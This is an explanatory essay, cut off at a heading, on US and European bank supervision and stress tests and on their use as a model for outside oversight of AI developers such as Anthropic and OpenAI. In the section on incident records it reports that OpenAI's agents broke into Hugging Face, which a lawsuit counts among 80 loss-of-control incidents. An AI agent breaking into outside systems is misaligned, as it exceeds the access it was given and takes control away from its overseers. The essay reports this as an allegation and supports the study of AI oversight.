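# Bank stress tests and confidential supervision as a template for overseeing AI developers

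## How banks are supervised, and why AI developers are compared with them

In the autumn of 2026 two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to admit outside evaluators to their internal systems, and Anthropic cited bank supervision as the precedent. Bank supervisors can demand information from a bank and use their judgement to decide what to look at and what to require. In the United States three federal agencies share the work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners, who inspect a bank's records, systems and people, monitor the largest banks all year round. Since 2009 the authorities have also run stress tests, which estimate how much each of those banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and have published results for each bank.

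The comparison with AI came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he pledged to give a team of outsiders continuing access much like an employee's, and pointed to banks, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took up that access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee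 level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Rules and supervision

A banking regulation is a general rule that an agency publishes in advance and applies to every bank of a given type. A bank either complies with it or does not. Supervision deals with one bank at a time and extends to conduct that no rule mentions. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, describes a continuing exchange in which supervisors and bank officials work out how the bank should follow official guidance. Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, but the bank usually does as they ask.

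The central rules concern capital, the funds that belong to a bank's shareholders. When borrowers fail to repay, the losses come out of capital first, and depositors are in danger only once it is gone. The rules are based on the capital ratio, which is capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets more likely to lose money count for more.

A bank with $100 billion of assets might hold $20 billion in US government bonds, $30 billion in home mortgages and $50 billion in loans to businesses. If the rules weight the bonds at zero, the mortgages at 50 per cent and the business loans at 100 per cent, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 15 + 50 = $65 billion. With $6.5 billion of shareholders' funds, its capital ratio is 6.5 ÷ 65, or 10 per cent. If the bank then writes off $2.6 billion of business loans, its capital falls to $3.9 billion, its risk-weighted assets fall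 to $62.4 billion and its ratio falls to 6.25 per cent. The ratio can also fall without any loss. If the bank had instead sold its government bonds and lent the proceeds to businesses, its risk-weighted assets would have risen to $85 billion and its ratio would have fallen to about 7.6 per cent.

This number stands in for what regulators care about, the chance that the bank will fail. Tarullo points out that an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory chimney, but nobody can directly measure a bank's probability of failure, so the rules have to rely on something observable. The number misses some risks. In the example, the $50 billion of business loans carries the same weight whether the bank checked its borrowers carefully or hardly at all, and government bonds carry zero weight even though they lose value when interest rates rise. An examiner can read the loan files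 to find out how the bank chose its borrowers.

There is no agreed standard for how far supervisors should go beyond the rules, and Congress has never specified how safe they should make banks. Until 1985, when the agencies adopted their first binding capital rule, supervisors' decisions about individual banks in effect determined how much risk the country accepted in exchange for more lending. Detailed rules now set that tradeoff. Tarullo suggests, though this is not official doctrine, that supervisors should protect it by catching activities that undermine the limits on risk, intentionally or not, without breaking any rule. Without an agreed standard, he observes, critics can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervisors. The lack of a standard also makes success hard to demonstrate, because a decade with few bank failures may owe as much to a healthy economy as to good examiners.

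### An examination from start to finish

Supervisors reach most of their conclusions about a bank through examinations. One examination might cover a large bank's lending on office buildings. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC from 2021 to 2025, describes examinations in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) as highly structured and very laborious. He writes that a team of up to a dozen people can spend six to twelve weeks on one.

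The work begins with planning, which Hsu calls annual, manual and bureaucratic. Specialists in each kind of risk and in each bank push for their own subjects, and committees narrow the list. Most priorities carry over from one year to the next. Once office lending is on the plan, the team sends the bank an information request, which might cover the lending policy, a sample of loan files, internal audit reports and board papers. The team and the bank then go back and forth over what the bank has supplied and what it means.

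During fieldwork, the examiners read the files and question the people who made the loans. They might find that the bank's policy requires a fresh valuation when a building loses its main tenant, but that loan officers have often skipped this step. This would be evidence of how well the bank is managed, as well as a concern for the loans themselves. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argues for supervising AI companies in a similar way in his newspaper column *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He describes the examiner's task as judging how competently a bank's leaders manage risk, rather than just checking that the paperwork is complete.

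The team then drafts a supervisory finding, a written demand that the bank correct the weakness. US agencies call such findings "matters requiring attention". Examiners must support each judgement with analysis and documents, so a draft is rewritten repeatedly before the finding is sent to the bank in a letter. The law forbids the bank to disclose this letter without permission.

The agency also uses the examiners' findings to set the bank's supervisory rating, generally once a year. The main rating system is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to find cash when needed) and sensitivity to market risk. The agency scores each component, and the bank overall, from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve has a separate system for large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks and their sister businesses. The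 scores are secret but have practical effects. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. A group that wants to combine an ordinary bank with an investment bank needs an overall score of 1 or 2 for the ordinary bank.

Follow-up can take longer than the examination. The bank submits a plan, in this case perhaps for a new system that flags buildings due for revaluation, and examiners later test whether it works and close the finding if it does. If the bank stalls, they can seek a private written agreement before turning to formal enforcement. Through formal enforcement, the agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove the officials responsible, and federal law generally requires the agency to publish such orders. The public may therefore first learn of a weakness long after an examiner recorded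 it.

These intermediate penalties are fairly recent. For much of its history, the OCC, which dates from 1863, could close a national bank that broke the law but had few lesser penalties, and closing a bank over a modest breach would have deprived local businesses of credit. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and the removal of officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. Tarullo notes that the agencies can also put pressure on a bank by withholding approval of a merger. Because many mergers are urgent, a bank with a deal pending may address its supervisors' complaints much more diligently than before.

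Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously as well as conducting individual examinations. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. Today's teams may be smaller, since the Federal Reserve decided in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. Tarullo cites this cut in discussing the current administration's lighter approach. Between examinations, a dedicated team reads the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily, and meets its managers. Some examiners are resident, meaning they work permanently at one bank. Long acquaintance helps them understand a complicated firm, but it may also lead them to see things as the firm does. According to Hughes, the OCC limits a lead examiner to five years at the same bank.

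The 2008 financial crisis exposed another weakness of dedicated teams. Hsu writes that they had applied different standards and that many believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve responded with committees and standard procedures. Supervisors also use horizontal reviews, in which they examine the same question at several banks at once so they can compare the answers. Hsu thinks the reorganisation made the teams more consistent, but also made them slower and left examiners less free to act on what they saw.

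### Why governments watch banks so closely

Officials read banks' internal papers all year, which happens in few other industries. One argument for this is that outsiders can learn little about a bank. An investor may learn from a bank's accounts what share of its assets is in commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made those loans or how far the buildings have since fallen in value. A bank can also change quickly, because it can move money to a new use far more easily than a factory can change its product. A modest line of business can therefore become a large risk between two annual reports.

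Banks are also vulnerable to runs. Depositors can demand their money at any time, but the bank has lent much of it out for years. If enough depositors lose confidence at once, the bank must sell assets quickly and may fail even if its loans would eventually have been repaid. Deposit insurance, which the United States introduced in the 1930s, gives insured depositors little reason to flee, but also little reason to care what the bank does with their money. The bank can then take larger risks because somebody else will bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Supervisors do some of the monitoring that insured depositors have little reason to do.

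Bank failures also spread. A bank that cannot repay another bank may cause that bank to fail too. A forced sale of bonds lowers their price, which weakens every institution that holds similar bonds and has to value them at the market price. Sometimes a failure spreads to other banks only because they resemble the one that failed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, depositors and investors grew nervous about other banks with many uninsured deposits, unrecognised losses on their bonds or close ties to technology companies, and two of those banks failed as well. Surviving banks may stop lending to sound businesses, which deepens the recession. A bank's shareholders do not bear most of this damage, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

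### What an AI developer keeps inside

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also know a great deal that outsiders cannot see. They guard the model weights most closely. These are the very large set of numbers that determines how a model responds, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's controls. Developers produce the weights in training runs, long computations that adjust the numbers based on data or on how well the model does at set tasks. During a run, they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which may behave differently from the version that customers eventually use.

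Many customers get access to a developer's newest model only after its own staff have used it for some time. During this internal deployment, the model may be writing software or running experiments before any outsider can test it. The company also holds records of what went wrong and details of its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and systems that monitor for suspicious behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what OpenAI may show its assessors, depending on the evaluation: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. One of the four organisations will also see behaviours that OpenAI has flagged and records of its interventions.

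Incident records are already in dispute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and, ITPro reports, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit, and an outsider would need OpenAI's records to check it.

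Anthropic argues for keeping such material private because some safety information could help malicious actors and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A METR study of the company's research shows both the value of access and its limits. The study began before the October arrangement and appeared in November 2026. Using internal data and interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge this pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

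Banking uses two different instruments for the same problem, stress tests and confidential examinations. A stress test applies one scenario to many banks and publishes the resulting figures, so investors, journalists and rival economists can compare the banks and argue with the officials. It covers only the dangers its designers included. An examiner can pursue whatever looks wrong, including a danger nobody had thought to model, but the finding goes to the bank and the examiner's superiors, and the public cannot easily tell whether the examiner missed something or whether anyone acted on the warning. The question for the banking cases since 2009 is what each instrument has contributed to the safety of banks or to holding anybody responsible when they fail.

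## The first published stress tests, in the United States in 2009 and Europe in 2010 and 2011

By February 2009 investors had stopped trusting what the largest American banks reported. The 19 biggest had lost about $400 billion in the eighteen months to the end of 2008, counting losses at firms they had acquired, and outsiders could not tell how much more they would lose. The Treasury had already bought preferred shares in the banks, which rank ahead of common shares if a bank fails, but it had not published an estimate of what each bank needed. On 10 February it announced a stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, and promised public capital to banks that the test found short of capital and that could not raise it privately.

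### Nineteen banks and two recessions

All 19 US-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets had to take part. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. The Federal Reserve's April 2009 design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, explains that supervisors wanted each firm to come through an unexpectedly bad recession with enough capital to keep lending, which is a stricter standard than staying solvent. Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh (2009), in *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions*, concluded from the exercise that supervisors cannot keep the financial system stable by looking at each firm in isolation.

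The banks had to project their results for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios. The baseline averaged three surveys of professional forecasters. The supervisors wrote the second scenario themselves and called it "more adverse".

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output (change, %) | −2.0 | 2.1 | −3.3 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment (average, %) | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
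| House prices (change, %) | −14 | −4 | −22 | −7 |

Based on forecasters' past errors, the supervisors estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that unemployment would reach the adverse level in 2010. They did not intend the adverse scenario as a worst case. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, above the scenario's figure for that year, and 9.6 per cent in 2010, below the figure for 2010.

Supervisors gave the banks a range of plausible two-year loss rates for each of 12 kinds of loan. In the adverse scenario, the range was 3 to 4 per cent for prime mortgages, 21 to 28 per cent for subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 per cent for credit cards. A bank could use a rate outside the range if it had evidence, but it needed especially strong evidence to use a lower one. The five firms with the largest trading businesses also had to estimate their losses if market prices moved again as they had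 in the second half of 2008.

More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then spent several weeks checking the banks' answers. They asked for details of the loans, such as borrowers' credit scores and the year each loan was made. They also made their own estimates, using the same methods for all 19 firms, and changed a bank's figures where they differed too much from these estimates. For credit cards, the supervisors' estimates were fairly close to the banks'. For revenue, the supervisors used their own number whenever it was lower than the bank's. They also examined more than 100,000 individual securities.

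The results were milder than they might have been because the supervisors counted losses on most loans only where they expected borrowers not to pay. They did not mark the loans down to the prices frightened buyers would have offered in early 2009. This is defensible if a bank can hold the loans until they are repaid, but a bank facing a run may have to sell them.

### The arithmetic of a stress test

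The bank in the earlier example has $30 billion of mortgages, $50 billion of business loans and risk-weighted assets of $65 billion. Its $6.5 billion of capital is all common equity, the funds of its ordinary shareholders. In this version, it has also sold $2 billion of preferred shares, and over two bad years it loses 8 per cent of its mortgages and 7 per cent of its business loans. It earns $2 billion before those losses, and must add $0.6 billion to its reserves for losses expected in the third year. The calculation below for common equity leaves out tax and dividends.

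| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Starting common equity | 6.5 |
| Revenue after running costs | +2.0 |
| Mortgage losses (8% of 30) | −2.4 |
| Business loan losses (7% of 50) | −3.5 |
| Addition to reserves | −0.6 |
| Ending common equity | 2.0 |
| Common equity needed (4% of 65) | 2.6 |
| Shortfall | 0.6 |

The ending ratio is 2.0 ÷ 65, or 3.1 per cent. The American test required at least 4 per cent in common equity at the end of 2010, and at least 6 per cent in Tier 1 capital, a broader measure that then included preferred shares. The invented bank meets the second target, since its common equity and preferred shares total 2.0 + 2.0 = $4 billion, or 6.2 per cent. It could make up its shortfall in common equity without new money by persuading preferred shareholders to swap $0.6 billion of their holding for common shares.

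The result depends heavily on the loss rates. The supervisors' adverse range for business loans was 5 to 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the bank ends with $3 billion of common equity and passes with a ratio of 4.6 per cent. At 8 per cent, its shortfall rises to $1.1 billion. An official can therefore decide whether a bank passes by choosing a number within a reasonable range. The calculation is possible only because one pool of money absorbs losses of every kind, and AI developers have no agreed counterpart to it.

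### The results and the Treasury's promise

Supervisors published the results on 7 May in a companion paper, the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They estimated that the 19 firms would lose $599 billion in the adverse scenario. The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1 per cent over two years, higher than American commercial banks had suffered in the 1930s. To absorb these losses, the firms would have their existing capital and $363 billion from revenue, after adding to their reserves. Measured from the end of 2008, ten firms were short of capital by a total of $185 billion.

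Almost all of that shortfall was in common equity. Like the invented bank, most of the ten had enough Tier 1 capital but held too much of it in preferred shares. Citigroup's Tier 1 capital was 11.9 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, but its common equity was only 2.3 per cent. Its shortfall fell from an initial $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion by May, largely because it had arranged to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such exchanges, asset sales and a good first quarter reduced the total for the ten firms to $74.6 billion, and Citigroup accounted for nearly four-fifths of the reduction. Bank of America still needed $33.9 billion, the most of any firm, followed by Wells Fargo with $13.7 billion and the car lender GMAC with $11.5 billion.

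The supervisors named every bank and published its estimated losses by type of loan. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that it was departing from the standard practice of keeping examination findings confidential because it believed openness would do more to reduce uncertainty. The design paper was already out, so an analyst could compare one bank's projected mortgage losses with another's and ask whether the difference made sense.

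A bank with a shortfall had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. It also had to review whether its directors and managers were capable of doing their jobs. The joint statement *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues, 2009) confirmed that, as a backstop, a bank could apply for Treasury capital worth up to 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or more on request. In return, the Treasury would receive preferred shares that could convert into common shares if the bank needed them to. For the invented bank, 2 per cent would be $1.3 billion, more than twice its shortfall.

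Nine of the ten banks filled their gaps by the deadline, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). The ten together issued $39 billion of new common equity and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares and gained $9 billion from selling businesses or assets. GMAC, the exception, turned to a separate government programme for the car industry. No bank drew on the backstop the Treasury had created for the test.

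### Europe publishes a test in the middle of a debt crisis

European supervisors had run a first test in 2009 without identifying individual banks. In July 2010 they published results for 91 banks, which held 65 per cent of the European Union's banking assets. By then investors were worried about governments as well as banks, especially Greece's government. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the exercise, but the banks made the calculations and each country's supervisor checked them. The adverse scenario in CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) combined a fall in government bond prices with a mild second recession, in which EU output stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4 per cent in 2011.

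Seven banks ended with Tier 1 capital below the pass mark of 6 per cent, and their combined shortfall was €3.5 billion. *EU bank stress tests*, from the Bank for International Settlements, lists them as five Spanish savings banks, Germany's Hypo Real Estate and a Greek agricultural bank. Another 20 banks passed with between 6 and 7 per cent.

The shortfall was small despite projected losses of €566 billion, including the bond shock, partly because the Europeans tested only Tier 1 capital. On that measure, the American supervisors would also have found almost no shortfall. Government aid also raised the results. CEBS's report put the state support included in the banks' capital at about €170 billion, while the press release from CEBS (2010) gave figures of about €197 billion and 38 institutions relying on it.

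The treatment of government bonds drew the most criticism. Banks divide their bonds between a trading book, for those they expect to sell, and a banking book, for those they intend to keep. The test applied the fall in bond prices only to the trading book, although banks held most of their government bonds in the banking book. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, the assumed loss was 23 per cent on five-year Greek bonds, 14 per cent on Portuguese and 12.3 per cent on Spanish. A bank with €1 billion of Greek bonds in its trading book and €9 billion in its banking book would have recorded a loss of €0.23 billion, instead of the €2.3 billion it would have recorded if the test had applied the same reduction to both books. In March 2012 private holders of Greek bonds had to accept a cut of more than half in their face value.

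The test's weakness became clear in Ireland within four months. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland had both passed, but by November 2010 depositors and lenders were pulling money out of the Irish banks. The government had guaranteed most of the banks' debts and had to accept an €85 billion rescue programme. European lenders and the International Monetary Fund supplied €67.5 billion, and the rest came from Ireland's own cash and pension reserves. The Central Bank of Ireland ran its own, tougher test in March 2011 and told four banks to raise €24 billion in capital.

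The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, made the next test stricter. It required a core Tier 1 ratio of 5 per cent, using a narrower measure of capital closer to common equity, and published about 3,200 figures for each bank. Eight of the 90 banks failed in July 2011, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Banks now had to make some provision for default on government bonds in the banking book, but they still did not have to value them at market prices.

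Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to local governments, passed comfortably with a projected capital ratio of over 10 per cent. In October 2011 it could no longer borrow enough to finance itself, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up and guaranteed its debts. Dexia held many bonds from troubled governments and paid for long-term assets with short-term loans. When its short-term lenders withdrew, its good two-year capital projection was of little help. The CEBS report had stated that the 2010 test did not cover liquidity, and the 2011 test also concentrated on capital.

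That December, the EBA valued banking-book government bonds at market prices, raised the capital target to 9 per cent, and calculated that European banks needed €115 billion. The two exercises measured different things, so the gap between July's €2.5 billion and December's €115 billion does not show the size of an error. It does suggest that a worried lender could learn little from whether a bank had passed in July. The detailed figures were more useful, because readers could apply their own loss estimates to each bank's holdings of Greek or Italian bonds.

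### Checking the starting figures

A stress test can also go wrong because the bank's starting figures are inaccurate. If a bank has been slow to admit that borrowers are in trouble, its starting capital is too high, and the error carries through to every later figure. To address this, the European Central Bank had supervisors and outside auditors review the loan files and valuations of 130 banks in 2014, before it took over the supervision of the largest euro-area banks. It then used the corrected figures in a stress test.

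The reviewers cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and reclassified a further €136 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing, meaning that the borrower was well behind or unlikely to repay in full. Twenty-five banks were short of capital by a combined €25 billion, though twelve of them had already raised enough during 2014 to cover their gaps. The review applied one definition of a bad loan across countries whose supervisors had used different ones. It also combined confidential examination with public disclosure, since examiners read the banks' files and the public saw the corrected numbers for each bank.

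The EBA dropped the pass mark in 2016. In its latest full round, in 2025, it tested 64 banks against a scenario of trade conflict and recession, in which their average common equity ratio fell by about 3.7 percentage points, to around 12 per cent. The banks still make the projections, within detailed constraints, and their supervisors challenge them. Supervisors use the results to help set how much capital they expect each bank to hold. After 2009, the Federal Reserve instead built its own models, which it long kept secret.

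### Why publishing results can stop a run or start one

If depositors know that a few banks are insolvent but not which ones, they have reason to withdraw their money from every bank. Sound banks also cannot sell shares at a fair price, because buyers fear that the bank is one of the insolvent ones. Stress test results that separate the sound banks from the others let the sound ones borrow again, but they also give depositors at the weak banks reason to withdraw.

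Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), give one reason that run can go too far. Because everyone can see a published result, a depositor may withdraw after a bad grade she believes is mistaken, expecting other depositors to act on it. They also warn that banks may arrange their business to look good on the test, and that traders who rely on the official results may do less research, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

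Disclosure can also destroy insurance. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that people can share a risk only while they do not know whom it will strike. Homeowners will pool the cost of fires, but if they knew in advance whose house would burn, the others would refuse to take part. Banks share risks in a similar way when they lend to one another or sell assets whose quality neither side knows.

Goldstein and Yaron Leitner built this "Hirshleifer effect" into a model in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). In a simplified version, each of ten banks must sell its assets for at least $100 million to stay in business. A strong bank's assets are worth $120 million on average and a weak bank's $60 million, and only the supervisor knows which banks are strong.

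In good times eight banks are strong and two are weak. If the supervisor says nothing, buyers pay the average value, (8 × 120 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = $108 million, and all ten survive. If the supervisor publishes every result, the two weak banks fail. In bad times six are strong and four are weak, so the average is $96 million and all ten fail if the supervisor says nothing. Publishing every result saves the six strong banks. But the supervisor can save nine by giving the same "pass" grade to the six strong banks and three of the weak ones, because the assets of those nine average exactly $100 million.

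The best policy in this model is therefore to reveal some information in a crisis, little in calm times, and almost never everything. The model assumes that investors understand and believe the grading rule. If a supervisor secretly passes a fourth weak bank, the average value falls back to $96 million, and buyers who suspect this will not pay $100 million for any bank that passed. After the Irish rescue, lenders had good reason to suspect that the European tests had passed weak banks.

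*Runs versus Lemons* (2017), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, models a government deciding how much to disclose about its banks. Secrecy leaves good banks unable to raise money, while disclosure may set off runs on bad ones. A government with room to borrow can run a more revealing test, because it can guarantee or recapitalise the banks it exposes. It may even spend less in the end than a poorer government that keeps its banks' condition hidden, because more of the sound banks can finance themselves. On this account, American supervisors could name the ten banks that needed more capital because the Treasury had the money to recapitalise them all. Ireland could not credibly promise to do the same for its banks in 2010.

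### What moved bank shares in 2009

Many writers credit the published results with restoring confidence in American banks. The main early evidence comes from Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which helped run the test. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, they concluded that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would have capital shortfalls, but learned something from the size of the shortfalls.

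They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around some news with the movement expected from the wider market. They estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial shares, using data from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis, and treated any unexplained return in 2009 as a sign of new information. The sample was the 18 tested firms with listed shares, which left out GMAC. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010), the working paper behind the article, gives these average unexplained returns, in per cent, over four three-day windows.

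| News | Banks later found short | Other tested banks |
|---|---|---|
| Test and backstop announced (9–11 February) | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Backstop terms; nationalisation disclaimed (23–25 February) | 24.6 | 1.9 |
| Methods published (23–27 April) | −3.9 | 3.2 |
| Results published (6–8 May) | 12.8 | 3.1 |

The largest movement came over three days in late February, more than two months before anyone saw a result. In those days the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks on the basis of the test. Asked whether some banks were too big to fail, he answered "Absolutely." The cost of insuring the weaker banks' bonds against default also fell, by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the stronger ones. Bondholders had little reason to care how much new government shares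 would dilute existing ones, so Peristiani and colleagues infer that investors were relieved at least partly because nationalisation seemed less likely.

Shares in the banks with shortfalls rose again when the results appeared, probably because investors had feared worse. Forecasts of the total shortfall had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion. To test this explanation, the economists used each bank's February jump as a stand-in for the shortfall that investors expected. After allowing for it, they found that banks with bigger announced shortfalls had lower returns in May. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011), a plainer account for the New York Fed's blog, takes this as evidence that supervisors knew things the market could not find out alone.

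This finding is suggestive but fragile. It rests on 18 banks, and the size of the shortfall explains almost nothing about the May returns unless the equation includes the February jump, which was largely a reaction to the government's promises. Using a calm year as the benchmark is also a problem. If weak banks' shares had become more sensitive to the market by 2009, a general rally would look like news about those banks in particular.

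Later studies differ on how much stress test results affected markets. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, point out that averages can hide information because good news for one bank cancels out bad news for another. Looking beyond averages, they find that the Federal Reserve's tests did inform investors. Neretina (2020) also reports that results moved American share and credit markets. But the literature survey in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* cites a 2014 paper, co-written by Neretina, that found no significant effect on the day of release. For Europe, it cites several studies that found clear reactions and one, by Petrella and Resti (2013), that found only a minor effect on shares.

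The sequence of events in 2009 suggests that disclosure alone did not restore confidence. Shares in the weak banks rose most when investors learned what the government would do for those banks. Shares in the next fifty largest listed banks, which the test did not cover, had no comparable rise in late February and drifted down relative to those of the tested banks soon afterwards. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that investors had noticed that the government had made no explicit commitment to these untested banks, although the banks' property loans were also getting worse.

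Public money alone does not easily explain why the panic eased, either. The government had been supplying capital, loans and guarantees since the previous autumn, and by May the Treasury held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms, yet the panic had continued into 2009. The test added a public estimate of how much capital each bank still needed, and private investors then put up much of the money. They knew that the Treasury would cover the shortfall at any bank they refused, which also made it safer for supervisors to publish a bad result. European supervisors published bank-by-bank figures in 2010 and 2011 without a common fund behind them, and the crisis went on. Their tests were also weaker and their governments were in financial trouble, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lacking a common fund, but it does not support the idea that publication alone is enough.

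## The Federal Reserve's secret stress test models and the decision to publish them

The Federal Reserve made the stress test annual in 2011 and began publishing results for each bank the following year. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to test the largest banks and publish a summary of the results. For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve kept most details of its models secret. A bank knew the hypothetical recession and its own results, but could not reproduce the calculation that connected them.

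### When the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's plan

In the early years, each large bank submitted a capital plan listing its intended dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve used its models to estimate the bank's capital in a recession, assuming the bank still made those payments. It could object on quantitative grounds if the bank's capital fell below a minimum, or on qualitative grounds if it distrusted how the bank measured its risks and planned its capital. After an objection, the bank needed permission to pay its shareholders more.

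In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to buy back $6.4 billion of shares and raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents. Citigroup's capital had stayed above the minimum throughout the test, but the Federal Reserve issued a qualitative objection. It found that Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its business abroad, and that the bank's own scenarios did not cover its full range of risks. Examiners had raised some of these weaknesses before, and Citigroup had not done enough to fix them. Its shares fell by more than 5 per cent the next day.

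Unlike an ordinary examination finding, this one was public, and shareholders immediately lost a payout. But banks complained that they could not tell what standard they had to meet. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Federal Reserve disclose more about how it reached these judgements.

The Federal Reserve exempted smaller and simpler banks from qualitative objections in 2017 and most of the others in 2019. It reasoned that banks had become much better at planning their capital and that ordinary examinations could deal with the remaining problems. The change also made those problems confidential again, so a bank with Citigroup's weaknesses would now learn of them in a private letter.

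### The stress capital buffer

In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced the quantitative objection with the stress capital buffer, an amount of common equity that a large bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. The formula appears in a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*:

Buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

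The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent. The invented bank from the earlier examples has $65 billion of risk-weighted assets and a starting ratio of 10 per cent. If its ratio falls to 6.8 per cent in this year's test, the drop contributes 3.2 points to its buffer. The $0.26 billion it plans to pay in dividends adds 0.4 points, bringing the buffer to 3.6 per cent. With the ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent, the bank must hold 8.1 per cent, or about $5.3 billion of its $6.5 billion in capital. The very largest banks also have a surcharge for their importance to the financial system. A bank that drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses.

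Under the old system, officials looked at the results and decided whether to object. The buffer turns the model's output directly into a legal requirement. Ignoring tax, every extra $65 million of losses the model projects for the invented bank raises its requirement by 0.1 percentage points.

The results can also swing widely from one year to the next. Goldman Sachs's buffer fell from just over 6 per cent to 3.4 per cent after the 2025 test. To reduce these swings, the Federal Reserve proposed in April 2025 to average the results of two consecutive tests, and its final rule will do so from 2028. The proposal averages only the fall in the capital ratio, while the dividend term still comes from the bank's current plan. The table shows the invented bank's buffer if one test goes badly and its dividend plan stays the same. It assumes that the capital ratio fell by 3.2 points in the test held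 the year before the table begins.

| Year | Fall in ratio (points) | Buffer from one test (%) | Buffer from two-year average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Averaging results over two years halves the jump, from 1.8 points to 0.9, but makes it last two years. Each year, the average changes by half the difference between the latest result and the result two years earlier. If results vary randomly from year to year, the typical change is therefore half as large, which matches the Federal Reserve's estimate that its final rules will reduce volatility by about 50 per cent.

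If the bad result in year 2 reflects a real increase in the bank's risk, however, averaging lets the bank operate for a year with about $0.6 billion less required capital than the latest test implies. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the proposal on broader grounds, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," Banking Dive reported.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

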